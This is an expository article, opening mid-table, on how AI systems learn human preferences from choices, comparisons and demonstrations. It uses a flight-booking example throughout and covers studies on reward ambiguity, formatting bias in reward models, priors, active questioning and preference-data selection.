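| Error-free comparisons of complete trips | At least potential shaping, the overall scale and rewards for unreachable steps | Not always, if outcomes depend on chance |

The last column shows when the ambiguity is harmless. A developer who only wants the best behaviour can accept any reward function in the set if the same behaviour is best under all of them. Error-free comparisons can leave reward functions that favour different behaviours because they don't show how strong the preferences are, as in the choice between a safe and a risky action.

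The "yes" answers hold only while the environment stays the same. If a new terminal raises the chance of making the tight connection to 90%, the trip's average score becomes 3.4 for the traveller who wants to make it and −2.2 for the one who wants to miss it. Two reward functions that agreed on every past booking now lead to opposite choices. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the feedback leaves redistribution open, the learned average reward for any action whose outcome probabilities change could be any number. Their proof assumes that rewards depend on the outcome as well as the action. They also show that combining kinds of feedback can reduce ambiguity, but only if each kind leaves different ambiguities. Most kinds leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so watching the person in several environments may help more.

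These results also assume that the learner has the right model of how people choose, which Skalse and Abate consider unrealistic outside very narrow domains. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, while behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, with a rate that falls over longer delays. A learner also can't safely infer the choice model from the same behaviour it uses to infer preferences. Skalse and Abate cite 2018 impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann, which show that degenerate explanations are always available to a learner that looks for the simplest joint explanation of preferences and choice model. For example, a traveller who prefers expensive flights but reliably books the opposite of what they want makes the same bookings as a traveller who prefers cheap flights.

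### Twenty choices and 4,096 features

A few choices can fit many different preferences, because real options differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) represents each option by an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that a language model computes from the option's description, and represents preferences by a weight on each number. Twenty choices constrain the weights in at most 20 directions. The weights could change by any amount in at least 4,076 other directions without changing the predicted probabilities for those choices.

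As with price and travel time, the ordinary Bradley-Terry update splits the credit among all the features on which the options differ. Suppose two flights differ by one unit on each of 100 features, but only price matters to the traveller. Training from zero weights until the flights' scores differ by two points gives each feature a weight of 0.02. The model then gives the chosen flight an 88% chance of being preferred. For a pair that differs only in price, it gives the preferred flight just a 50.5% chance, and for a pair that differs in everything except price, it still gives one flight an 88% chance. People rarely make this mistake. In an example from Wojtowicz and colleagues, a student picks Brown University over Penn State, and most people would think the reason was class sizes rather than alphabetical order.

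Two features are confounded when they vary together in the data, so that either could explain the choices. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined about 50,000 comparisons by users of a public chatbot leaderboard. The preferred responses contained lists more often than the rejected ones (39% against 32%), but they were also longer (192 words against 160 on average). These figures can't show whether users liked the lists, the length or the content that came with them.

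A reward model can learn a preference for formatting from very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons after removing every example that contained the format being studied. They then tested it on 200 pairs of responses that differed only in format, where an unbiased model should favour each version half the time. It favoured the version with a list in 51% of pairs and the version with bold text in 57.5%. Next they added a few training pairs in which the formatted version won against the same response without the format. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the model favoured lists in 77.5% of test pairs and bold text in 88%. For lists, 0.14% was enough to reach 71.5%. That is about a hundred examples at most, since the original pool had 71,600 pairs.

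Such a small number of examples was probably enough because nothing in the remaining data contradicted them. With no lists in the other training pairs, the data barely constrained the weight the model gave to lists, and the added pairs differed in nothing else that could explain the preference. Even with the formatted examples deleted, the model still favoured bold text, which it had never seen in a comparison. Chatbots trained with the biased reward models then used the favoured formats more often.

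### Comparisons that depend on missing context

Some ambiguity comes from context that the options don't reveal. If someone asks a chatbot why the sky is blue, the better answer depends on whether a physicist or a five-year-old is asking. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, see missing context as one possible explanation for why human annotators agree on only about 65% of comparisons in some datasets.

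To test how much context matters, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which every pair of responses comes with two contexts, each favouring a different response. In one example, a user wants an essay about why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context favours an essay with nutritional and historical facts, and the other favours an essay about the effect on the food industry. Without context, a reward model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With context, the same model was right 86.7% of the time, and a version they trained to use context reached 98.5%. GPT-4 Turbo generated the examples, and Pitis and colleagues designed them to be easy to judge once the context is known, so real contexts may be harder to use. On RewardBench, where the preferred response is usually clear without context, adding context raised the original model's accuracy only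 from 81.8% to 83.3%.

Usually nobody states the context, so the learner has to guess it. Let $\Delta$ be the true gap between two responses' scores, $c$ the true context and $\hat c$ the guess, with hats on $\Delta$ for the model's estimates. Pitis and colleagues show that

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

The first term is the model's error when it knows the context. The second is the error added by guessing the context wrong, which is zero wherever both contexts lead to the same gap. An assistant that mistakes a business trip for a holiday will still recommend the right flight if one flight is both cheaper and faster. Guessing also becomes easier when one context covers many choices. Pitis and colleagues found that a model could infer a useful user profile from only 16 to 32 of a person's comparisons.

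### Assuming that only a few features matter

A learner can reduce the remaining ambiguity by assuming that most features are irrelevant. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, calculate how much this helps. They measure the squared error in the estimated score gaps, averaged over the pairs in the data. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, the best guaranteed error is proportional to $d/n$. If only $k$ features have non-zero weights, it falls to

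$$\frac{k}{n}\,\log\frac{d}{k}.$$

If ten of 4,096 features matter, $d$ is 4,096 and $k\log(d/k)$ is about 60. Up to constants, the learner needs about 68 times fewer comparisons for the same error. If it already knew which ten features mattered, the 60 would fall to 10. The logarithmic factor comes from having to find the relevant features, and 20 choices are still too few for that.

Trying every possible set of ten features would take far too long, so Yao and colleagues instead add a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The resulting estimate's error is close to the best possible if the features aren't too strongly correlated. Otherwise, their upper bound on the error shrinks only with the square root of $n$. If two features are perfectly confounded, the penalty can't identify which one matters, since either would fit the choices. The error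 measure also covers only the compared pairs. A model could have almost no error on choices between flights where one is both cheaper and faster, and still be wrong about how the traveller would trade money for time.

Gains on real data were modest. On human comparisons of chatbot responses, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.9% when Yao and colleagues trained two small language models in full, and by at least 3% when they trained only the last layer of one of them. The model used about 4.5% of that layer's 2,048 features with 800 comparisons, and about 7.5% with 3,200. Some of that increase is expected, because the penalty weakens as the data grows. But because the number of features used grew, the experiment can't show that human preferences depend on a small fixed set of them.

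### Naming the features that matter

Wojtowicz and colleagues use a language model to find the relevant features before anyone makes a choice. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. Sample pairs of options from a collection, ranging from similar to very different.
2. Ask the language model for reasons to choose each option.
3. Have the model condense those reasons into a few named dimensions, such as emotional depth or humour for films.
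4. Have the model judge which option in a pair scores higher on each dimension, with ties allowed, and turn these judgements into scores with a Bradley-Terry fit.
5. Find the direction in the embedding space that best predicts the scores on each dimension.

The result is a basis of ten directions for films and ten for moral dilemmas. A person's preference then has ten weights instead of 4,096, and each weight has a name. This also allows people to correct the model in words. After each choice, the interface can display statements such as "You aren't into action intensity" and let the person edit them. The learner averages these answers into a vector $\bar\theta$ and chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimize

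$$-\sum_t \log \sigma(\theta^\top u_t) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $u_t$ is the difference between the chosen and the rejected option on the ten dimensions. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, $\lambda$ pulls the weights towards zero, and $\mu$ pulls them towards what the person said.

In two preregistered experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, 450 people each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas and 449 each made 20 choices about films. One group only made choices, a second could also approve or remove the model's statements, and a third could also adjust each statement on a five-level scale from "prefer to skip" to "love" (worded differently for the dilemmas). The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the person's other choices. They compared the model with ten random directions for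 the group that only made choices, and with the same named basis without the edits for the other two groups. People also compared two summaries of their own preferences, one from each model, on a scale where positive numbers favour the model with edits.

| What people did | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Summary preference, dilemmas | Summary preference, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only chose | +8.1 points | +6.8 points | – | – |
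| Approved or removed statements | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Changed statements on a scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

The named basis beat a random one by 8.1 and 6.8 points, but a random basis is easy to beat. Ten random directions out of 4,096 capture on average only 0.24% of the variation between options, while the named directions capture about 15%. The ten directions along which the options vary most are a harder baseline. The named basis did better than these on dilemmas and equally well on films. For films, then, the names made the model easier to read and edit but no more accurate than a standard statistical method.

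Edits helped most after only a few choices, and their advantage faded as the choices accumulated. When people approved or removed statements about films, their edits didn't improve accuracy, yet they clearly preferred the summaries that included those edits and rated those models' predictions more highly. People may simply like a summary that repeats what they have just approved. The two measures don't cover exactly the same models, because people judged summaries produced with the live interface's settings, while the accuracy figures come from models that Wojtowicz and colleagues later refitted with better settings. Even so, a user's approval is weak evidence that a preference model has become more accurate.

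The interface also proposes a statement based on the choice the person has just made. If the person accepts it without much thought, the learner counts the same choice twice, once in the Bradley-Terry loss and once in $\bar\theta$.

### Priors learned from other users

An assistant that has served many travellers can use their choices to form a prior for the next one. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, tested this with a tutoring chatbot and simulated students. Each student asked 24 questions and, for each, chose between answers in two of six teaching styles. After every session, the algorithm fitted a mixture of preference types to all the completed sessions and used it as the prior for the next student.

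They measured excess regret, which is how far the displayed answers fell short of the best available one, minus the shortfall that is unavoidable when showing two different answers. Across three groups of 350 new students, the learned prior reduced excess regret by 23% to 26% compared with learning about each student from scratch. The reduction was 14% to 16% among the first quarter of students and 27% to 31% among the last quarter.

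Other people's preferences help only if the prior also captures how much people differ. If half of all travellers care only about price and half only about time, the average traveller cares about both, unlike any real traveller. On one group of students, two existing methods that learn a population average did worse than learning each student from scratch. Those methods also choose which answers to show differently, so averaging may not fully explain the result. But replacing the fitted population with a single, narrowly spread type also raised excess regret, by 9% to 30%.

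Puech and colleagues added a safeguard that uses the learned prior only while it predicts the choices in completed sessions better than learning from scratch does. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, the algorithm without this safeguard had 13% more excess regret than learning about each user separately. The safeguard removed this difference. The students in the tutoring test were also simulated, by a language model that agreed with two of the researchers on 74% and 73% of 204 comparisons. The researchers agreed with each other on 70%.

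### Priors elicited from a language model

A new service has no earlier users to learn from, so Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, get the prior from a language model. They ask it questions such as how much this traveller would pay to save an hour, then convert the answers into weights. They don't ask for weights directly because a weight has no natural unit. If the answer is $50 per hour and the weight on price is −1 per $100, the weight on travel time is −0.5 per hour. Flight A ($200, 8 hours) then scores −6 and flight B ($400, 6 hours) scores −7, so before seeing any choice the assistant gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The converted weights become the centre of a normal distribution with a fixed spread, which the assistant updates by Bayes' rule as choices arrive.

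Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on seven datasets of human choices, with 100 held-out people from each. The table shows accuracy before the first observed choice when the language model also received facts about the person, such as age and income. The uninformed prior has the same spread but is centred on zero. The population prior comes from other people's choices on the same task and uses the same personal facts.

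| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Language model's prior | Population prior | Language model's accuracy advantage over the uninformed prior as choices arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London trips (LPMC) | 21.6% | 61.9% | 78.3% | Gone after one choice |
| Electric or petrol car (EV) | 48.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% | Gone after one choice |
| Beer | 35.1% | 48.2% | 54.0% | Gone after one choice |
| New cars, China (Cars CN) | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.1% | Falls to 1–3 points |
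| Swiss intercity travel (Swissmetro) | 25.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% | Persists |
| New cars, US (Cars) | 33.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% | Persists |
| Credit cards (Bank) | 51.0% | 62.7% | 74.5% | Persists |

Where the advantage persists, it is only 2 to 4 points by the last choice that everyone in the dataset reached. The largest initial gains are inflated because the uninformed prior did worse than chance on the London and Swiss data. On the three datasets where one choice cancels the accuracy advantage, the elicited prior still led to better probabilities, as measured by log-loss, the average of the same negative logarithm that reward models minimize. Better probabilities might help an assistant that decides whether to ask before booking, though not one that only picks the top option.

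Measured by log-loss, the language model's prior was as useful as surveying between about 6 and 40 people, depending on the dataset. Measured by accuracy, it was as useful as surveying at most about six people on every dataset except the beer data, where the figure was about 65. On most datasets, leaving out the facts about the person barely changed these values, so most of the benefit came from general knowledge of the task. Asking the same language model to predict the next choice from past choices was never significantly better than updating the elicited prior, and was up to 18 points less accurate.

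After the first few choices, the main weakness of the language model's prior was its assumption about how preferences vary between people. When Arcanjo and colleagues kept the model's central estimates but took the pattern of variation from the population data, the learner improved faster on every dataset except the Swiss one. This fits the result with simulated students, where a prior also needed to capture how people differ.

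### When a prior acts as an anchor

The stronger a prior is, the more contradictory choices it takes to overturn it. Suppose an assistant starts out 99% sure that a traveller cares only about price, but the traveller actually cares only about time and chooses an expensive, fast flight over a cheap, slow one. The assistant's confidence falls to 93% after one such choice, 64% after two and 20% after three. If the traveller's chosen flights were always both cheaper and faster than the alternative, even a long record of choices would fit the assistant's belief, but its confidence would still come entirely from the prior.

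Such a prior is justified if 99% of similar travellers do care only about price. It acts as an anchor when it is narrower than the knowledge behind it justifies, and language models seem prone to producing priors that are too narrow. Arcanjo and colleagues also asked their model for a plausible range around each answer, and had to widen those ranges about 16-fold before the learner could learn as fast as it did with the fixed spread. If the prior is a normal distribution, a spread 16 times too narrow means the learner needs roughly 256 times as many choices to move its estimate equally far. The researchers also tried using the variation among eight repeated answers as the spread. After six observed choices, that learner gave the Swiss travellers' actual choices a typical probability of about 47%, compared with 54% for the fixed, wider spread.

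What people say about themselves can also have too much influence. In their live experiments, Wojtowicz and colleagues set $\mu$ to 2, which pulled the weights too strongly towards the edited statements. When they chose $\mu$ by its accuracy on other participants in the dilemma study, it almost always fell between 0.01 and 1.

To detect this kind of anchor, an experimenter would have to give the same choices to learners with different priors, or check how often a learner's inferences are right when it assigns them 99% probability. Changing the order of the choices wouldn't reveal the anchor, because exact updating gives the same result in any order, even when the prior is bad.

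## How much one informative example helps

Information theory provides a measure of how much an example helps a learner tell candidate preferences apart, and the learner can also use it to decide what to ask next. For simplicity, suppose that in each comparison the cheaper flight scores 1 for cheapness, the faster flight scores 1 for speed, and all other scores are 0. The price preference has weights (2, 0) and the time preference has weights (0, 2), which gives the same two-point gaps as before. The assistant again starts by giving each preference a 50% probability.

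The assistant's uncertainty is the entropy of its belief. If it puts probability $p$ on the price preference, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. When the traveller takes the cheaper, slower flight, the learner's belief in the price preference rises from 50% to 88%, and entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.53. That choice therefore supplies 0.47 bits, almost half of what there is to learn in this example. A second choice of the same kind supplies 0.40 bits, and a third only about 0.1. Choosing a flight that is both cheaper and faster supplies no information, however often it happens.

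A choice can also increase uncertainty. If the traveller first takes the cheap, slow flight and then the expensive, fast one, the assistant's belief returns to 50% and it loses the 0.47 bits it had gained.

On three of the seven datasets that Arcanjo and colleagues used, a single choice by a real person eliminated the accuracy advantage of a language model's prior. But identifying a preference takes more information when there are more candidates. In Qiu and colleagues' flight task, identifying one of the 624 candidate preferences takes 9.3 bits, while five choices among three flights can supply at most 7.9. The assistant may need much less than 9.3 bits to recommend the right flight, though.

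### Choosing the next question

A comparison between two options supplies at most one bit, and usually less. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls this an important limitation of learning from comparisons and proposes active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions. Before asking, the learner doesn't know what the answer will be, so it averages over the possible answers. The result is the expected information gain. With $\theta$ for the preference and $q$ for the answer, it is

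$$I(\theta; q) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_q\big[H(\theta \mid q)\big] = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(q \mid \theta)\big].$$

The two expressions are always equal. Under the first, a good question leaves the learner less uncertain about the preference. The second is easier to apply. It takes the learner's uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the learner already knew the preference. That remaining uncertainty comes from the person's inconsistency. The table applies the second expression to an assistant that assigns 50% probability to each preference.

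| Question | Chance of the first flight, price preference | Chance of the first flight, time preference | Assistant's uncertainty about the answer | Person's own uncertainty | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and slow, or expensive and fast | 88% | 12% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 bits |
| Cheap and fast, or expensive and slow | 88% | 88% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Two identical flights | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
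| Cheap and slow, or expensive and fast, with half-point gaps | 62% | 38% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 bits |
| Cheap and slow, or expensive and fast, with four-point gaps | 98% | 2% | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 bits |

The best question is one that the traveller can answer easily but the assistant can't predict the answer to. If the assistant considered only how unpredictable the answer was, it would rate a choice between two identical flights as highly as the best question in the table. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, prove that volume removal, a leading method at the time, has this flaw. Their example is a car that asks its owner whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The question splits the range of possible speeds in half, but nobody could answer it reliably.

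To choose a question, their robot samples possible sets of weights from its current belief. For each question it could ask, it calculates how likely each answer is under each sampled set and uses these probabilities to estimate the expected gain. It asks the question with the largest expected gain, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and starts again. The robot plans only one question ahead because finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable in general.

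In simulations of four tasks, each repeated 100 times, the information-gain method learned faster than volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues also tested it with 15 people on simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 people on a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which method each question came from. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

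A learner can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. Suppose a question must have an expected gain of more than 0.1 bits to justify the traveller's effort in answering it. The first question has an expected gain of 0.47 bits. If the answer favours the price preference, asking again has an expected gain of 0.21 bits, which is still above the threshold. After two matching answers, a third question has an expected gain of only 0.04 bits, so the assistant should stop. Bıyık and colleagues present this as the optimal stopping rule, but their proof adds up the gains of questions fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover cases where the assistant uses one answer to choose the next question. For example, asking whether a trip is for work might reveal little about the traveller's weights but still be worthwhile if the answer lets the assistant ask a much better question next.

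People vary in how well they choose informative questions. In *Active Iterative Social Inference in Multi-Trial Signaling Games* (Achimova, Scontras and colleagues, 2023), participants tried to learn which shapes, colours or textures a simulated partner liked. They asked for an object by naming one feature, watched which object the partner picked, and then estimated the partner's preferences. If the scene contains a red circle, a red square and a blue cloud, a participant who wants to learn about shapes can get informative feedback from the ambiguous request "red", because the partner must choose between a circle and a square. Asking for "blue" reveals nothing, since only one object fits.

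The partner always picked its favourite available feature, so a choice among three shapes could supply 1.6 bits and a choice between two could supply 1 bit. Ranking three shapes takes 2.6 bits, so one choice of each kind could be enough to learn the full ranking. The analysis covered 95 people, who each made four requests to each of four partners. Achimova and colleagues scored each request from 0 to 1 by how close it came to the most informative one available. Participants' average scores explained 46% of the variance in how well they inferred the partners' preferences. People who reason well may both make better requests and draw better conclusions, so this correlation doesn't show how much the requests helped. By a conservative estimate, 55% of participants chose vague requests on purpose, while some others consistently avoided them.

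### One demonstration and fifteen comparisons

A demonstration can supply more than one bit of information because it is a choice among many options. If a traveller books one of 1,000 available flights, the booking could in principle supply almost 10 bits. It usually supplies far fewer, since many different preferences would lead to the same booking.

Bıyık and colleagues tested how much one demonstration adds to a series of comparisons and whether its timing matters. They used four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket and reaching with a robot arm. The learner received a demonstration before its 15 comparison questions in one condition, after them in another, and not at all in a control condition. They ran each condition 100 times with randomly chosen true weights and measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones in direction.

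The demonstration clearly helped, especially when the learner had asked only a few questions. Its timing mattered much less. Results were consistently better when the demonstration came first, but the differences were small, and smallest for the robot arm.

The two sequences contained different feedback, so this small advantage isn't an order effect as defined earlier. A learner that has already seen the demonstration can ask better questions. If a booking has shown that price matters, the assistant can ask about legroom instead. Bıyık and colleagues argue that putting the demonstration first therefore always supplies at least as much information as putting it later. This argument holds for a single question but may not hold for several, because picking the best question at each step doesn't guarantee the best series.

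The simulations probably overstate how much a real demonstration would help. The simulated users answered according to the same choice model that the learner assumed, and the demonstration was the best behaviour for that user among the clips in the question pool. Because this demonstration was free of human error, the researchers set its reliability, $\beta$, ten times higher than in their other experiments. They used only one demonstration because more would have made the difference between the orders very small.

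Another of their simulations shows how much the quality of demonstrations matters. On three tasks, they compared learners that started with zero, one or three demonstrations. The table shows how many comparisons the learner needed, with and without a demonstration, to get equally close to the true weights.

| Task | Comparisons needed after one demonstration | Comparisons needed without a demonstration |
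|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. Three demonstrations worked better than one for the spacecraft and, early on, for driving. For the robot arm, three worked worse than one but better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute the worse result with three to the difficulty of demonstrating the arm task well. Each flawed demonstration made the learner more confident in inaccurate weights, and the comparisons then had to undo that confidence.

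In a study with 15 participants and a physical robot arm, many participants found the arm hard to steer from a keyboard and struggled to give good demonstrations. They judged that a robot trained on one demonstration and 15 comparisons did the task better than one trained on five demonstrations. In several cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations had learned to avoid an obstacle so strongly that it didn't reach for the goal when the obstacle was closer. The study had no robot trained on comparisons alone, so it can't show how much a real person's single demonstration contributes.

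More recently, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) questioned whether developers should use demonstrations and comparisons in separate stages. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, they train a neural reward model on both together, treating each demonstration as preferred to everything the agent has done so far. On four simulated control tasks with 16 runs each, this method outperformed the common practice of training on demonstrations first and comparisons second. The feedback was again synthetic. Their method also used rankings of the demonstrations, which the two-stage method couldn't use, so the advantage doesn't come only from combining the stages.

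Brown and colleagues suggest that a reward model may lose what it learned from demonstrations when training moves on to comparisons. The robot that updated by Bayes' rule avoided this problem because its belief kept the demonstration's full contribution. Brown and colleagues also varied the mix of feedback while holding the overall amount roughly constant. Demonstrations alone worked best on two tasks, demonstrations with comparisons on a third, and a mix that also included examples of bad behaviour on the fourth, so a demonstration isn't always worth more than the comparisons it replaces.

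### Examples chosen to teach

How much an example reveals also depends on how it came about. Achimova and colleagues cite an experiment by Kushnir and colleagues in which infants as young as 18 months watched an adult take toys from containers with different mixtures, and used the mixture to infer what the adult liked. Suppose someone takes five toy frogs in a row from a large box. If only one toy in five is a frog, this would happen by chance about once in 3,125 attempts, so the person probably wants frogs. If the box contains only frogs, an observer can't tell from those five toys whether the person prefers frogs.

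A person who is trying to teach also selects the example that will help the learner most. Suppose a third candidate preference is that the traveller cares equally about price and time, with weights (1, 1). The assistant starts by giving each of the three candidates a probability of one third. The traveller can show it one of three sample choices: cheap and slow over expensive and fast, expensive and fast over cheap and slow, or cheap and fast over expensive and slow.

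An assistant that treats the example as an ordinary choice uses only the Bradley-Terry probabilities. After seeing the cheap, slow flight chosen, it assigns a probability of 59% to the price preference, 33% to caring about both and 8% to the time preference. After seeing the cheap, fast flight chosen, it still assigns one third to each, because that choice is equally likely under all three preferences.

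Now suppose the assistant knows that the traveller is teaching and always picks the most helpful example. A traveller who cares only about price would show the cheap, slow flight, and one who cares only about time would show the expensive, fast one. For a traveller who cares equally about both, all three examples are equally helpful, so that traveller picks one at random. If the assistant sees the cheap, slow flight, it can assign the price preference a probability of 75% instead of 59%. The cheap, fast flight gave no information as an ordinary choice, but now the assistant can be certain that the traveller cares about both, because a traveller with either of the other preferences would have shown a different flight.

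Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) call this kind of selection pedagogical sampling. In their model, a teacher with preference $\theta$ picks example $d$ with a probability that depends on how strongly the example would lead the learner to the right answer:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid \theta) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(\theta \mid d)^{\alpha}.$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how selective the teacher is. At $\alpha = 0$ the teacher picks examples at random, and as $\alpha$ grows the teacher's choices approach the perfect selection in the flight example. The learner applies Bayes' rule with the teacher's selection probabilities as the likelihood.

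These inferences go wrong if the traveller wasn't teaching. Suppose a traveller who cares only about price books ten flights, each of which happens to be both the cheapest and the fastest available. An assistant that treats the bookings as ordinary choices still gives each of the three possible preferences a probability of one third. An assistant that treats them as lessons from a moderately selective teacher, with $\alpha = 2$, becomes 93% sure that the traveller cares equally about price and time, because a teacher who cared only about price would have shown it a cheap, slow flight by now. Each further booking like these makes it more confident in the wrong answer. If it had assumed a perfectly selective teacher, it would have ruled out the traveller's true preference after one booking.

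The opposite mistake, treating a real lesson as an ordinary choice, does less damage in this example. The assistant learns less than it could, but it doesn't become confident in something false. It can also still benefit from good teaching. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho et al., 2016) found that people behave differently when demonstrating a task to someone than when just doing it. Standard algorithms that infer rewards from behaviour learned better from the deliberate demonstrations, even though they made no allowance for teaching.

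Sometimes a learner can infer a preference without seeing anyone act. Shah and colleagues (2019) study what a robot can learn from the state of a room when it first arrives. If an intact vase stands where people often walk, they have probably been taking care not to knock it over. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would have a 10% chance of breaking it each time they crossed the room, and someone who did care would never break it. After 20 crossings, someone who didn't care would have left the vase intact only 12% of the time. If the robot was initially 50% confident that the person cares, seeing the intact vase should raise its confidence to 89%.

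The inference depends heavily on the room's history. If the person moved in this morning and has crossed the room once, seeing the same vase should raise the robot's confidence only to 53%. A robot that wrongly assumes a long history will be overconfident for much the same reason as an assistant that wrongly assumes it is being taught. Both misjudge what they would have seen if the person's preference had been different.

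### Close calls or clear differences

Active questioning reduces the number of questions a person has to answer. Two recent studies of chatbot training instead started with comparisons that were already labelled and looked for a smaller subset that would train a model as well as the full set. They reached opposite conclusions about which comparisons to keep.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, recommend training reward models on comparisons in which one response is clearly better than the other. They first trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot responses. They then ranked the comparisons by the gap between the model's scores for the two responses, and trained a new reward model on those with the largest gaps. They used each reward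 model to train a chatbot, and used GPT-4 to judge how often the chatbot's responses were better than the ones people had chosen in the dataset.

| Chatbot | Reward model trained on all comparisons | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The best large-gap subsets contained 40% to 60% of the data. These results look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers tried several subset sizes and reported the best result on the test prompts. The Llama 2 reward models also had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons whichever subset they learned from. When Lin and colleagues instead kept the comparisons with the smallest gaps, accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing.

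Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend selecting comparisons in which the two responses score similarly. They scored each response by how much more probable it was under a preference-trained chatbot than under the same chatbot before that training. They then ranked comparisons by the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score and kept the lowest 10%. The table shows the accuracy on RewardBench of a separate reward model trained on each subset.

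| Dataset | Source of labels | Lowest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Anthropic Helpful-Harmless | People | 70.5% | 68.0% | 71.1% |
| Skywork | Synthetic | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Synthetic | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | Synthetic | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

The selected comparisons beat a random subset on every dataset, but the full data did better on four of the five. On Skywork, the selected subset did especially badly on reasoning questions, with 61% accuracy against 84% for the full data. But selecting the subset and training a chatbot directly on it took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for training on all the Skywork comparisons. Neither study reduced the amount of annotation, because both methods needed the labels before they could select anything.

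Both papers give theoretical reasons for their choice. Qi and colleagues point out that a comparison with a small gap produces a larger training step than one with a large gap. But mislabelled comparisons can produce the largest steps.

Lin and colleagues argue that a single label misrepresents a close comparison. If 60% of people prefer one response, a dataset with one label per comparison records that preference as if everyone shared it. They measure the resulting error in the loss, which for one comparison is $(1-p)^2 \Delta^2$, where $p$ is the true chance of the recorded choice and $\Delta$ is the gap between the model's scores. They then average the two factors separately, as if unrelated. But if the gap determines $p$, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the error is zero for an exact tie, largest at a gap of about 1.3 points and close to zero for very large gaps. So the argument supports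 preferring a four-point gap to a one-point gap, but doesn't show that ties are harmful.

Noisy labels might explain the conflict. Annotators are more likely to disagree or make mistakes on close calls, so close calls should work better than clear differences only when labels are reliable. Lin and colleagues found some support for this when they had GPT-4 judge 512 of their comparisons 12 times each. Its judgements matched the original labels 83% of the time in the fifth of comparisons with the largest gaps, but agreement was much weaker where the gaps were small. Luo and colleagues also found that near-even labels can make a reward model worse.

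But noise can't be the whole explanation. If it were, low-gap comparisons should have done worse than random ones on the two datasets labelled by people, and they did better on both. On the Helpful-Harmless comparisons that Qi and colleagues used, which appear to come from the same collection as those of Lin and colleagues, the low-gap subset beat a random one by 2.5 points. The gain was 1.7 points on the other human-labelled dataset and between 1.3 and 4.0 points on the synthetic ones, so there is no clear difference between the two kinds of data.

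The two studies conflict partly because they define a gap differently. Lin and colleagues ignore its sign, while Qi and colleagues keep the sign and start with the lowest values. When the model strongly prefers the rejected response, the comparison therefore counts as a clear difference for Lin and colleagues but as a difficult case for Qi and colleagues.

| Chosen score minus rejected score | What the gap means | Lin and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
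|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | The model strongly agrees with the label | Keep | Drop |
| +0.2 | The model sees a close call | Drop | Keep if there is room |
| −4 | The model strongly disagrees with the label | Keep | Keep first |

If the model disagrees with at least 10% of the labels, the lowest 10% contains only disagreements and no close calls that the model got right. Some of these disagreements are labelling errors, and others are cases the model has yet to learn. The results may show that training on a model's mistakes helps, which is different from showing that close calls are informative.

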